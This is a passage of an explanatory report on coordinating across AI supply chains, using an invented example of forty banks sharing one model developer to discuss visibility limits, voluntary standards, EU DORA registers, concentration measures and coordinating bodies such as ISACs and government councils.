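# How industries coordinate over AI suppliers that no single organisation controls

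## How AI supply chains work and where voluntary standards stop

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that make, host, adapt and use an AI system. Few organisations do all of this themselves. A hospital or bank that uses AI usually sends data over the internet to a system that another company built and runs. That company depends on others that the hospital or bank has never dealt with. An upstream provider is a firm that supplies a model, data, computing or software that another organisation's AI system depends on. A downstream firm is an organisation that builds on or uses what upstream providers supply.

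Downstream firms in the same industry tend to share upstream providers that none of them can direct or inspect. Together, though, they can work out which providers they share, report faults to each other, pay jointly for an audit, or take a complaint to someone with power over the provider. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long done versions of this with other kinds of suppliers. How much of it carries over to AI depends on how the AI supply chain is structured.

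### The route of one complaint

A bank might buy an AI assistant that sorts customer complaints by urgency and drafts replies. When a customer reports a payment she didn't authorise, the bank's computers forward her message to the vendor, the firm that built the assistant and sells it to banks. The vendor's software adds written instructions on how to classify and answer complaints, then sends everything to a model developer, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model and offers it to others. It does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's program use another's. The developer's model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips from another company. The answer returns along the same route, and a draft reply appears on a bank employee's screen a few seconds later.

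Researchers divide this chain in different ways. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists six roles, including separate ones for suppliers of training data and for intermediaries that do jobs such as data labelling or monitoring. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and the Oxford cyber security centre GCSCC, describes five layers, from hardware to user interface. One company can also fill several roles. In a typical chain shown in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), a single cloud company hosts one AI service, sells another, and runs the servers for the finished application.

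For the complaints assistant, the view from each step looks roughly like this:

| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its designs, its orders, hardware faults | The hardware and the software built into it |
| Cloud company | Which of its services customers run, and how heavily | Capacity, prices, terms of service |
| Model developer | Training data, test results, known weaknesses | The model, its terms, the date of its withdrawal |
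| Vendor | Its own software, the model's answers, whatever the developer publishes | Instructions, filters, the choice of developer |
| Bank | The complaints, the drafts, what staff do with them | How far staff rely on the drafts; whether to keep the product |
| Customer | The reply | Nothing, except by complaining again |

Knowledge and control sit in different places. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the mismatch from a regulator's side: developers know the limits of their models and not the uses, while the firm at the end knows its use very well and may be ignorant of weaknesses that somebody further back has already identified. No one in the chain has the complete picture. (Their word for the vendor is "deployer". The EU's AI Act gives that name to the organisation that finally uses the system, which causes endless confusion.)

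The table makes the vendor's position look slightly stronger than it is. The vendor can choose another developer, but according to Hopkins and colleagues, an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. The developer has more freedom. Cobbe and colleagues report that providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will. The bank's assistant can therefore start behaving differently even though neither the bank nor the vendor has changed it.

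### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can find out about its own supply chain, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn, but it may have no means of knowing who is further along the chain. Here the vendor is one step away from the bank, the developer is two, and the contractor who labelled the developer's training data is beyond the horizon. The bank can also learn which developer stands behind its assistant and still have no access to the model or its test results.

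The developer, likewise, has no particular reason to know that its model is sorting fraud complaints. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the developer made the model and what the bank does with it, and in many chains nobody knows both. The bank can still feed its assistant a few hundred old complaints and count how many fraud cases it missorts, without knowing anything about training data. Cobbe and colleagues' conclusion that risk management is arguably the wrong approach to such systems therefore seems too strong. But the bank can't learn from this test why the errors happen, or whether the next update will bring more of them.

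Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm may not learn of a risk upstream. The provider may keep it quiet, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The provider may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way two companies' technologies interact. Disclosure rules could reduce secrecy, but they help little with interactions. Suppose a model update makes answers slightly longer, and the vendor's software cuts off everything past a fixed length, including the line that marks a complaint as urgent. Each company could disclose everything it knows about its own part, and the bank would still not know about the problem until complaints went missing.

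There is little survey evidence on how much of their AI supply chains organisations can see. Plexal and GCSCC report that 78% of respondents had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, and that 28% had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. The survey had only 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so those percentages represent about fourteen and five people. All the respondents were taking part in a workshop on the subject. It would be unwise to generalise from this sample to any industry.

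Organisations are probably becoming less able to see who is in their AI supply chains. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2023 that the parties in a chain can vary with the data that passes through it. For example, a system that detects a face in a video might call a second company's service to identify the person. Agentic AI systems, which receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it, can add to this variation by bringing in other AI systems and tools while they work. A bank's January list of suppliers may therefore not describe the chain that handled a complaint in March.

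### What the standards ask about suppliers

The usual advice to a firm in this position is to adopt a voluntary standard, a published set of practices that no authority enforces. Two especially prominent ones are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how an organisation manages its AI.

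NIST released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's web page describes it as intended for voluntary use and announces a further profile for operators of critical infrastructure, for which NIST published a concept note in April 2026. NIST also offers a Playbook of suggested actions, from which it says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" as they like.

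Suppliers get a fair amount of attention. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the list of outcomes at the heart of the framework, an organisation should have:

- policies for the risks that third parties bring, and contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems (Govern 6.1 and 6.2);
- a map of the risks in every component, with its own internal controls for each (Map 4.1 and 4.2);
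- regular monitoring of third-party resources and of pre-trained models (Manage 3.1 and 3.2);
- a process for telling affected parties about incidents and errors (Manage 4.3).

The Playbook advises organisations to test third-party systems and watch for warning signs such as an erratic release schedule or thin documentation. NIST also suggests considering a backup for vital third-party systems. A 2024 supplement on generative AI, which myctrl.tools reproduces, covers keeping an inventory of third parties with access to the organisation's content and recording where the organisation relies too heavily on third parties.

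If the bank's assistant starts filing fraud complaints as general enquiries after a model update, monitoring picks up the fault and staff sort the complaints by hand under the contingency plan. The bank tells the people affected, and it may share what happened with a public incident database or with other organisations that run similar systems. It presumably also writes to the vendor. If the fault persists, the final step in *Manage*, the part of NIST's Playbook on responding to risks, is to decommission "third-party systems that exceed risk tolerances." The bank then switches the assistant off, but the model goes on misfiling complaints at every other bank that uses it.

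Govern 5.2 comes closer to reaching the developer. It calls for the team that developed or deployed a system to regularly build "adjudicated feedback" from others into its design. But this helps the bank only if the developer has chosen to adopt the framework, and NIST names no outside adjudicator. NIST also acknowledges in the same document that whoever runs one stage of an AI system's life often can't fully see or control the other stages.

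ISO/IEC 42001 has about the same limit. In a published comparison of its framework with the final draft of the standard, NIST matches the framework's two main supplier items to the headings "Allocating responsibilities" and "Suppliers". It pairs another heading, "External reporting", with collecting feedback from outsiders and giving users a way to report problems, which suggests that the heading covers reports coming into the organisation rather than going out. In any case, a standard binds only those who adopt it or sign a contract that requires it. A bank that fully meets the standard can ask its vendor for a correction, and can insist on one if their contract allows. But the bank has no contract with the developer, which is an indirect supplier, meaning a supplier of its supplier.

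It would be unfair to blame NIST or the ISO committee for this, since neither can give a bank authority over another company. The practices still do some good. A bank that has followed them knows which AI products it uses and who is responsible for each, and has a way to keep working when one fails. Without such an inventory, a bank can't compare suppliers. Leaving a supplier is also a real sanction, if the bank has an alternative.

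In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. They found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more professional, and more companies were using toolkits and guidelines, but many practitioners still lacked training and support from their employers. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. This is decent evidence that guidelines change what people do at work, but it doesn't show whether AI systems fail less often as a result.

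*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) compares five governance frameworks and rates NIST's Govern function as the strongest on procurement. The rating needs some caution because the paper also credits NIST's framework with an "Explain" function that it doesn't have. The paper's more useful observation is that older supply-chain security rules assume the customer acquires software. The bank instead pays for individual answers from a model, which the model's owner can replace overnight.

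### What an external escalation path needs

The bank lacks an external escalation path, meaning a defined way to take an unresolved problem to a body outside the supply relationship that can compel a response. Such a path has five parts, and an organisation can easily write a procedure that has only three of them and achieves nothing.

| Part | For the complaints assistant | Nearest thing in NIST's framework |
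|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 2% of fraud complaints misfiled for a week, with test cases to prove it | Risk tolerances and incident thresholds that the bank sets for itself |
| Deadline | Ten working days for the vendor and developer to fix or explain the fault; then the matter moves up | None for the supplier |
| Recipient with power over the provider | A body that can order the developer to act, or make refusal costly | None |
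| Duty to respond | The developer must answer the recipient; the recipient must give the bank a decision | None |
| Protection for whoever reports | No dismissal for the employee, no loss of service for the bank | Protection for insiders who report serious problems |

(The 2% and the ten days are only examples.)

Without a trigger, banks have to argue each time about whether a problem is serious enough, and a bank that has only misconfigured its own software can waste everyone's time. The deadline is there to stop a provider from answering "we are looking into it" for months.

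The hardest part is finding a recipient that can act on reported problems. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, observes that some companies selling directly to customers won't have the power or access to deal with every risk. Brown calls for mechanisms to pass problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. These mechanisms are necessary, but a supplier can ignore the reports it receives. Reports also need to reach a body that can act on them, either a public authority with legal powers over the supplier or an industry body whose disapproval costs the supplier money. That body needs a duty to act, or it could ignore the reports too.

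A firm in an AI supply chain may need protection when it reports a supplier, much as an employee does when she reports her employer. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers using their control of APIs to shut down businesses and evade scrutiny, under contracts that allow it. A vendor whose whole product runs on one developer's model will hesitate to sign a complaint about that developer.

### Forty banks

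In an invented example, forty banks of equal size each buy a complaints assistant from one of ten vendors, with four banks to each vendor. Eight of the vendors build on a model from developer A and two on a model from developer B, so thirty-two banks depend on A and eight on B.

One bank finds a fault in A's model. The bank's vendor will probably respond, because the bank is a quarter of its customers for this product. The vendor can't repair the model, but it can rewrite the model's instructions, add a filter, or rebuild the assistant on B's model at its own expense. To A, the bank is one thirty-second of the demand from one product in one industry, and A very likely sells to many industries. Losing A would disrupt the bank's complaints department, while losing the bank would hardly affect A. Cobbe and colleagues treat this imbalance as the source of the provider's power.

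Threatening to switch vendors also gives the bank little leverage over A, because seven of the nine other vendors build on A too. If the bank picks a new vendor without asking which model it uses, there is a seven in nine chance that the bank will still be paying A indirectly.

Real banks differ in size, and Hopkins and colleagues note that large enterprise users can have notable influence over model and infrastructure providers. A very large bank might well be able to speak directly to A's engineers. It might also get a private arrangement that doesn't help the other thirty-one banks.

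Finding faults also costs money. Suppose a thorough test of A's model for this use costs $160,000, and finding and repairing the faults would save each of the thirty-two banks $10,000 on average. A bank that paid for the test alone would lose $150,000, so none does. If all thirty-two split the bill, each pays $5,000 and gains $5,000 on average after paying its share, and the sector gains $160,000.

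They may still fail to do it. If A runs one model for all its customers, a repair reaches every bank, including those that paid nothing. A bank that stays out while the others go ahead keeps the full $10,000, twice what it gains by joining. Economists call this free-riding. At least sixteen banks must pay for the test to be worth their while, and with exactly sixteen, each pays $10,000 and only breaks even. A bank that cares only about its own costs will pay if it believes the test would fall through otherwise, but with thirty-two banks involved, each can easily believe the test will go ahead without it. The banks could agree to withhold the findings from anyone who hasn't paid, but that penalty has little force once A has repaired the model for everybody.

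Banks could still cooperate, because they deal with each other for decades and remember who paid last time. One large bank might also find the test worth buying for itself. But the $10,000 figure also depends on A repairing what the banks find. If A declines, the banks will have spent $160,000 on identifying problems that remain unfixed.

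## Finding the upstream providers that a sector shares

The thirty-two banks that depend on developer A can share the cost of testing its model only if they know about each other, and they probably don't. Each bank has a contract with one of ten vendors, so the sector appears to have ten suppliers of equal size. To find A, somebody has to trace each vendor's suppliers at least one step back and compare the results across banks.

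### From one bank's list to a map of the sector

Tracing suppliers is slow, so a bank should decide what is worth tracing before it starts. A workable order is:

1. List every use of AI, including the ones nobody bought as AI. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, give the example of a tablet for medical records whose keyboard starts suggesting words after an update. The person typing may not notice the change. Employees also summarise work emails with tools that their employer never approved. A list drawn only from purchasing records would miss both.
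2. Rank the uses by importance. It helps to ask what would happen if the system stopped for a day, and separately what would happen if it made errors for a week. Staff can sort complaints by hand when the assistant stops. If it quietly misfiles fraud reports, nobody knows to step in.
3. Record the direct supplier of each use, with its legal name, the contract, the job it supports and how hard it would be to replace.
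4. Trace the indirect suppliers behind the important uses. Sheh and Geappen sort them under data, models, programs and infrastructure, and separate those who create a component from those who host it. For the complaints assistant, A creates the model and a cloud company hosts it, and either could cause a failure. The bank has to ask the vendor who they are.
5. Merge the banks' records, so that all the entries for A end up together. A bank can do the earlier steps alone, but it can't do this one.
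6. Update the records whenever a supplier or model changes, and recheck them on a fixed date in case nobody reported a change.

### What tracing does to the numbers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They take each supplier's percentage share, square it and add up the results. A single supplier with the whole market scores 10,000. In the forty-bank example, the index depends on where in the chain the shares come from:

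| Level | Shares | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors, by contract | Ten with 10% each | 10 × 10² | 1,000 |
| Developers, one step up | A with 80%, B with 20% | 80² + 20² | 6,800 |

Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the probability that two random picks from the forty banks share a supplier, if the same bank can be picked twice. That probability is 10% for vendors and 68% for developers.

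The index could rise again one step further upstream, reaching 10,000 if A and B both rent computing from the same cloud company. But a faulty model could still be more dangerous than a cloud failure, because it might misfile complaints for weeks, while everyone would notice a cloud failure within minutes. The index also doesn't measure how quickly a bank could switch suppliers, so the records need to cover each supplier's importance and ease of replacement as well as its name.

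### Registers that firms must keep

In the EU, the law already requires much of this from financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes each firm keep a register of information, which is a record of all its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) lays the register out as a set of linked tables. If the bank were in the EU and treated complaints handling as a critical function, its table of supply chains would contain something like this:

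| Provider | Rank | Who receives its service |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1 | (left blank) |
| Developer A | 2 | Vendor |
| Cloud company | 3 | Developer A |

All three rows include the reference number of the bank's contract with the vendor, so a reader can trace the chain. Other tables record which function the service supports and how serious its loss would be. For critical functions, the bank also rates how replaceable the provider is, on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable", and gives the date of its last audit. This can be an audit shared with the provider's other customers, but a certificate that the provider supplies doesn't count.

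However, the register has a large gap. Apart from some arrangements within corporate groups, a bank has to record subcontractors only where they "effectively underpin" a service that supports a critical or important function, and the bank makes that assessment itself. If all forty banks decided that sorting complaints wasn't critical, their registers would list ten vendors and no developers, and the index calculated from those registers would be 1,000.

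Even for critical functions, the rule covers only subcontractors whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. A cloud company clearly qualifies. The contractor that labelled A's training data probably doesn't, because the assistant would keep running if that contractor closed, even though its labels could be causing fraud complaints to be sent to the wrong place. The list of providers and the table of supply chains also identify companies but have no column for a model's name or version, so they don't distinguish a bank using A's old model from one using A's new model.

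DORA leads to a merged record. National authorities collect firms' registers and pass them to the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, which use them when choosing providers to designate for direct oversight. The Commission gives the register's purposes as firms' own risk management, supervision and that oversight. It doesn't include showing banks which providers they share, and a bank can't work that out from its own register.

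### What the UK survey found

A survey is less thorough than a register, but regulators can use one to ask how well firms understand what they have bought. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey AI use in financial services every two years. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

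Third-party products made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated as high materiality, roughly the ones that matter most to the business, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only about 7% of all systems had that rating. Multiplying 53% by 7% suggests that a little under 4% of reported systems were both highly material and bought from outside. It seems manageable for a sector to start by tracing those.

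The trend is less certain than the 2026 figures. DIGIT notes that the regulators cautioned against comparing years directly because the respondents and the scope had changed. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten systems or fewer, so the 39% may describe large firms better than small ones.

The survey also found that only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Wraight adds that 81% relied instead on contracts and vendor assurance, the evidence that vendors provide about their own products. Firms were rating themselves, and people may well overrate their understanding of something they built, but a gap of 53 percentage points is hard to dismiss. This lack of knowledge also limits what a survey can reveal about indirect suppliers,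 because a firm can't name a developer it doesn't know about.

Concentration figures depend on whether firms name the vendor that sells them an AI product or the developer of the model it runs on. DIGIT reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms listed. The equivalent figure in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) was 73%, and CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary of that edition, puts the top three at 44% for models and 33% for data. These figures make models look much less concentrated than cloud services. But in the forty-bank example, the top three vendors would have 30% of the sector if a survey asked banks who supplies their AI, while two developers would have all of it if the survey asked whose model the AI runs on, provided the banks knew. If some firms in 2024 named a vendor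 when asked for a developer, the 44% is too low.

The Bank of England said in its response to a parliamentary inquiry that members of its AI Consortium, a forum it runs with the FCA, were working on concentration risks, including those from outside model providers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), produced with the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and others, lists critical third-party dependencies among the emerging systemic risks that policymakers are trying to manage.

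### Mapping from public documents

Researchers can also build a map without asking firms for information. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started with 36 organisations that provide AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract pairs of organisations, and the relationship between them, from more than 13,000 documents. After merging variant names and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

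Some of these links form chains that a list of contracts would not show. In one, ByteDance accesses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The data is public and searchable by company.

Cen and colleagues found that the most connected 10% of companies held about 80% of all established relationships between companies. For relationships that concern AI models, the concentration index was 360 on the scale used above, or 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. A group of about 28 equally connected companies would have the same score, but the actual group had 1,204. Chips and computing were more concentrated, with an index of 540.

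These figures are much lower than the forty banks' 6,800, but the two indexes measure different things. The forty-bank index measures what share of one sector depends on each developer for one product. Cen and colleagues counted publicly reported relationships across the whole AI industry, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions. They expect weighting companies by revenue to show more concentration.

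They also argue that their coverage of models must be fairly good because the equivalent of 28 companies is below the 36 they started from. This argument is weak. A search for 36 names will return those names in a large share of the results, so some of the concentration probably comes from the search itself.

The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original documents. Forty-five were correct on all five points checked: the article's title, the two names, the type of relationship and its status. They couldn't check four of the others, and the fifth had the wrong status. This is a good result for automated extraction, but it doesn't show how many relationships the search missed. The check also didn't cover who supplies whom, which a map of suppliers has to get right.

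Coverage is the bigger problem for a sector. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their data is densest around the large developers and comes mainly from English-language sources. Private deals don't appear. A small vendor of complaints software might well be missing, along with the link between A and four banks. A group of banks could partly fix this by adding their ten vendors to the search program, which accepts extra starting names. They would need to read the underlying documents before acting on a link, because about 80% of the links rest on a single document.

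### Bills of materials

All three kinds of data identify companies better than they identify the parts of a particular AI system. A bill of materials lists those parts. Sheh and Geappen compare it to record-keeping in the food industry, where a manufacturer notes the batch number of each ingredient and can work out which products to recall if one batch is contaminated. If a vendor kept a similar record for its assistant and heard about a fault in one version of A's model, it could check immediately whether it used that version.

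Two standard formats for describing software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models. These fields mainly cover a model's training datasets, origin, licence and integrity (whether anyone has tampered with it). Developers sometimes describe its performance and suitable uses in a separate document called a model card, which Sheh and Geappen liken to a nutrition label rather than an ingredients list.

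Broader versions are still in development. A community group under the US cybersecurity agency CISA is working on common fields for AI, but it focuses more on the model and its training data than on how people build software around them. The British TAIBOM project aims to describe the whole chain, from training data to results, but when Sheh and Geappen wrote about it in 2025, it covered only a single neural network.

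A typical bill of materials for the complaints assistant would list A's model and, if A disclosed them, its training datasets. It wouldn't include how often the model misfiles fraud complaints. It might also leave out the vendor's written instructions and the length limit that can cut off an urgent flag, although either could cause the fault. A bill of materials also describes a system at one moment, so if A replaces its model, the bill becomes wrong, and the vendor may not know to update it.

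### Where the map goes wrong

Some vendors will refuse to name their developer, perhaps because they regard it as a trade secret. Suppose two of the eight vendors that use A refuse. The map then shows A with 60% of the sector, B with 20% and another 20% unknown. Assuming each vendor uses one developer, the index is 6,800 if both vendors use A and 4,200 if they use two other developers. Leaving out the unknown banks would give 6,250, which looks precise but is no better supported than any other number in the range. It would be more honest to publish the range and keep asking the two vendors.

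Inconsistent names can distort the index more than missing ones. Twelve of A's banks might record A under its product's name, twelve under a subsidiary's name and eight under its parent company's. Software that treats these names as different suppliers will calculate shares of 30%, 30% and 20%, plus 20% for B, and the index will drop to 2,600 even though every bank gave a defensible answer. Cen and colleagues had the same difficulty deciding whether to count Google DeepMind as part of Google. They combined the two, but someone studying cloud services might want them separate.

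DORA addresses this by requiring an official code for each provider and for its ultimate parent company. A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information* recounts that the Commission rejected the supervisory authorities' draft because it wanted firms to be able to choose between a global identifier and an EU one. The authorities objected to the EU identifier, but the final rules allow either, except that companies outside the EU must be identified by the global one. The rules also ask for both codes where both exist, which should make matching easier.

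Codes don't prevent other mistakes. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, the European Banking Authority announced an extra review of the registers' data quality in February 2026 and warned that firms might have to resubmit them in April. The authority presumably added the review because the earlier data contained errors.

Entries also go out of date. Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* explains that the registers describe the position on 31 December of the previous year. If B's two vendors moved to A in January, all forty banks would depend on A and the true index would be 10,000, but the registers would show 6,800 until the next year's submission. A yearly update is reasonable for a five-year contract but too slow for a model that a vendor can swap in an afternoon. Banks could require vendors to report a change of developer when it happens, and keep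 the yearly check to catch changes that vendors forgot to report.

An accurate map is also sensitive. Someone who wanted to disrupt thirty-two banks at once could use it to choose a target, and a vendor could use it to find its rivals' customers. DORA registers also include what each firm pays its direct providers every year. Whoever merges the records could hold the full map and send each bank only the part that concerns it. A bank that uses A's model could then learn that thirty-one others also depend on A, without learning which ones. If that bank wanted to split the $160,000 cost of a test, the holder of the map could forward its invitation to the others.

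## Choosing a coordinating body and giving it legal cover

Someone has to hold the merged map, pass invitations between banks that don't know each other, and write to developer A on behalf of its thirty-two banks. A coordinating body is an organisation through which a sector's firms do this kind of work together. A sector rarely needs to create one, because four kinds already exist.

| Kind of body | Who belongs | Who pays | What it may ask of suppliers | Where the answers go |
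|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) | Firms of one sector | Members, sometimes with a government grant | Anything, but suppliers can refuse | To members, under the centre's own rules |
| Council convened by government | Firms, trade associations and agencies that a government department approves | Government, plus members' own time | Anything, but it can only recommend action | To the department and the council |
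| Forum run by a regulator | People the regulator invites | The regulator, and members' own time | Anything; an order needs separate legal powers | To the regulator first |
| Association of model developers | Developers | Developers | Whatever its members have agreed to tell each other | To other developers |

None of these bodies automatically has the power to make A fix its model. They differ in how easily a bank can speak frankly and in whether A has any reason to listen.

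### Bodies that members own

An ISAC is a member organisation that lets firms in one sector exchange security information. Finance, health care and water all have one in the United States. For the forty banks, the ISAC for finance is the obvious first choice because it already has rules about who may see a report, and no supervisor takes part in its discussions. But ISACs developed to deal with cyberattacks, and an analyst who can recognise malware may not know how to tell whether a language model is misfiling fraud complaints.

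Annual fees reduce free-riding. If an ISAC paid for the $160,000 test of A's model out of its general budget, each of the forty banks would contribute $4,000, and no bank could avoid paying without leaving the ISAC. But the eight banks that use developer B would be paying to test a model they don't use, so they would reasonably expect B's model to be tested next.

Grants are a less dependable source of money. For example, the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves US state and local governments. For years the federal government paid much of the cost and members joined free. In March 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut about $10 million a year from the Center's funding. The remaining federal agreement ended that September, and the Center began charging for membership.

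A similar loss would be awkward for the banks too. Suppose their coordinating body costs $240,000 a year and a grant covers half, so each of the forty banks pays $3,000. If the grant ends, the fee doubles to $6,000. If ten banks then leave, it rises to $8,000 for the remaining thirty, and a few more may question whether membership is worth the fee. Small banks, which are least able to test a model themselves, are likely to leave first.

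ISACs can work directly with developers. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC to explore how AI could improve the cyber defences of state and local governments. The pilot is about using AI for security, not handling members' complaints about AI, but it could still give MS-ISAC access to OpenAI engineers when a model causes problems. It could also make MS-ISAC slower to criticise OpenAI, so members would be wise to ask in advance who handles complaints about a partner.

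### Councils that government convenes

From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let US infrastructure operators discuss threats with the federal government in private. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished it in March 2025. The oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until legal protections returned, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD.

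The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived at the start of July 2026. It allows councils for a single infrastructure sector, for several sectors together, for an industry that spans sectors, and for a region. The multi-sector type looks the most useful for AI, because banks and hospitals that depend on the same developer could sit on one council, perhaps with the developer.

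Industries used to choose their own representatives, but federal agencies can now recommend people, and CISA's director makes the final decision. FDD thinks this could let CISA convene people faster than if it had to wait for an industry to agree, but wants the agency to publish its selection criteria and let sectors nominate members. That seems right, because a bank that expects officials to pick the council will be less candid about a developer those officials favour.

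ANCHOR-CI's first term is also only two years, though the Secretary of Homeland Security may extend it (HSToday, *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*). CISA was still setting up the structure in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

Commentators disagree about whether the new councils legally protect their members. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that gave companies the confidence to share information. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* makes the same complaint and says the old protection let executives discuss incidents "without antitrust or regulatory exposure". FDD,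 however, says ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

They are probably talking about different protections. According to a CyberScoop article that favours the new system, CIPAC rested on an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires public notice of meetings, balanced membership and public records. ANCHOR-CI keeps this exemption, so its councils can meet in private. But meeting in private doesn't give anyone immunity from lawsuits and, by the article's account, people can still request the records under the Freedom of Information Act.

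If that account of CIPAC is correct, it may have given its members less legal protection than they believed. Their belief still mattered, because companies talked when they felt safe and some stopped when they didn't. A new body should therefore list its protections in writing, with the legal basis for each, before it asks anyone for a report.

### The AI-ISAC and its neighbours

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), working with two other federal offices, to establish an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

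By then the project had reached a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official who later became its acting director, said that the government was considering "a couple of different options", that he knew of no timeline, and that he wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. About seventeen months after the plan came out, there is still no public sign of a launch, so a sector that needs somewhere to take AI problems next year shouldn't plan on the AI-ISAC.

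The administration has been quicker to set up other bodies. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It brings AI developers and providers of essential services together to share the flaws that advanced models find and to coordinate repairs. The White House's cyber director didn't say which developers had joined, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reported that two weeks later the government had still published no guidance on how companies could take part or what confidentiality they would have.

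The Gold Eagle clearinghouse wouldn't help much with the complaints assistant, because the defect is in the model itself. The clearinghouse would be a sensible place to report a security flaw that an AI model found in a bank's payment software. But a model that files fraud reports as general enquiries can harm customers without any security breach.

In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) notes that CISA was missing from the task force, which is odd because CISA runs the ANCHOR-CI councils. The task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting. On 12 November its members discussed how operators might report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, and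 what standards might apply when developers report safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters' account, reports that the meeting produced no rule or legal protection.

A more orderly arrangement would add AI to the sixteen official critical infrastructure sectors. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed this in August, with CISA in charge. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports a former homeland security official's prediction that any attempt to name a lead agency would set off a turf war. Designation would bring federal services, such as threat intelligence and help with incidents, mostly to developers and data centres. The banks would have a counterpart to talk to but would gain no power over it.

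### Forums run by regulators

The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together people from inside and outside finance to discuss how firms use AI and what could go wrong, and it is already looking at concentration risk. It is a good place to show that thirty-two banks rely on one developer, because the people listening can change policy. It is not suited to getting an urgent fault repaired, since it gives views and doesn't handle individual cases.

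The Bank also has a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, whose name suggests that members exchange information rather than give advice. Before speaking at either forum, a bank should find out whether its supervisors may use what it says against it. For example, a bank that admits its assistant misfiled 400 fraud complaints also admits that its own monitoring missed the errors. A regulator can address this by publishing a rule that it won't open an enforcement case based on information from the forum, except where there is serious harm or concealment. Without such a rule, banks will tend to send people who disclose very little.

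### The developers' association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and ways to exploit them, threats such as unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.
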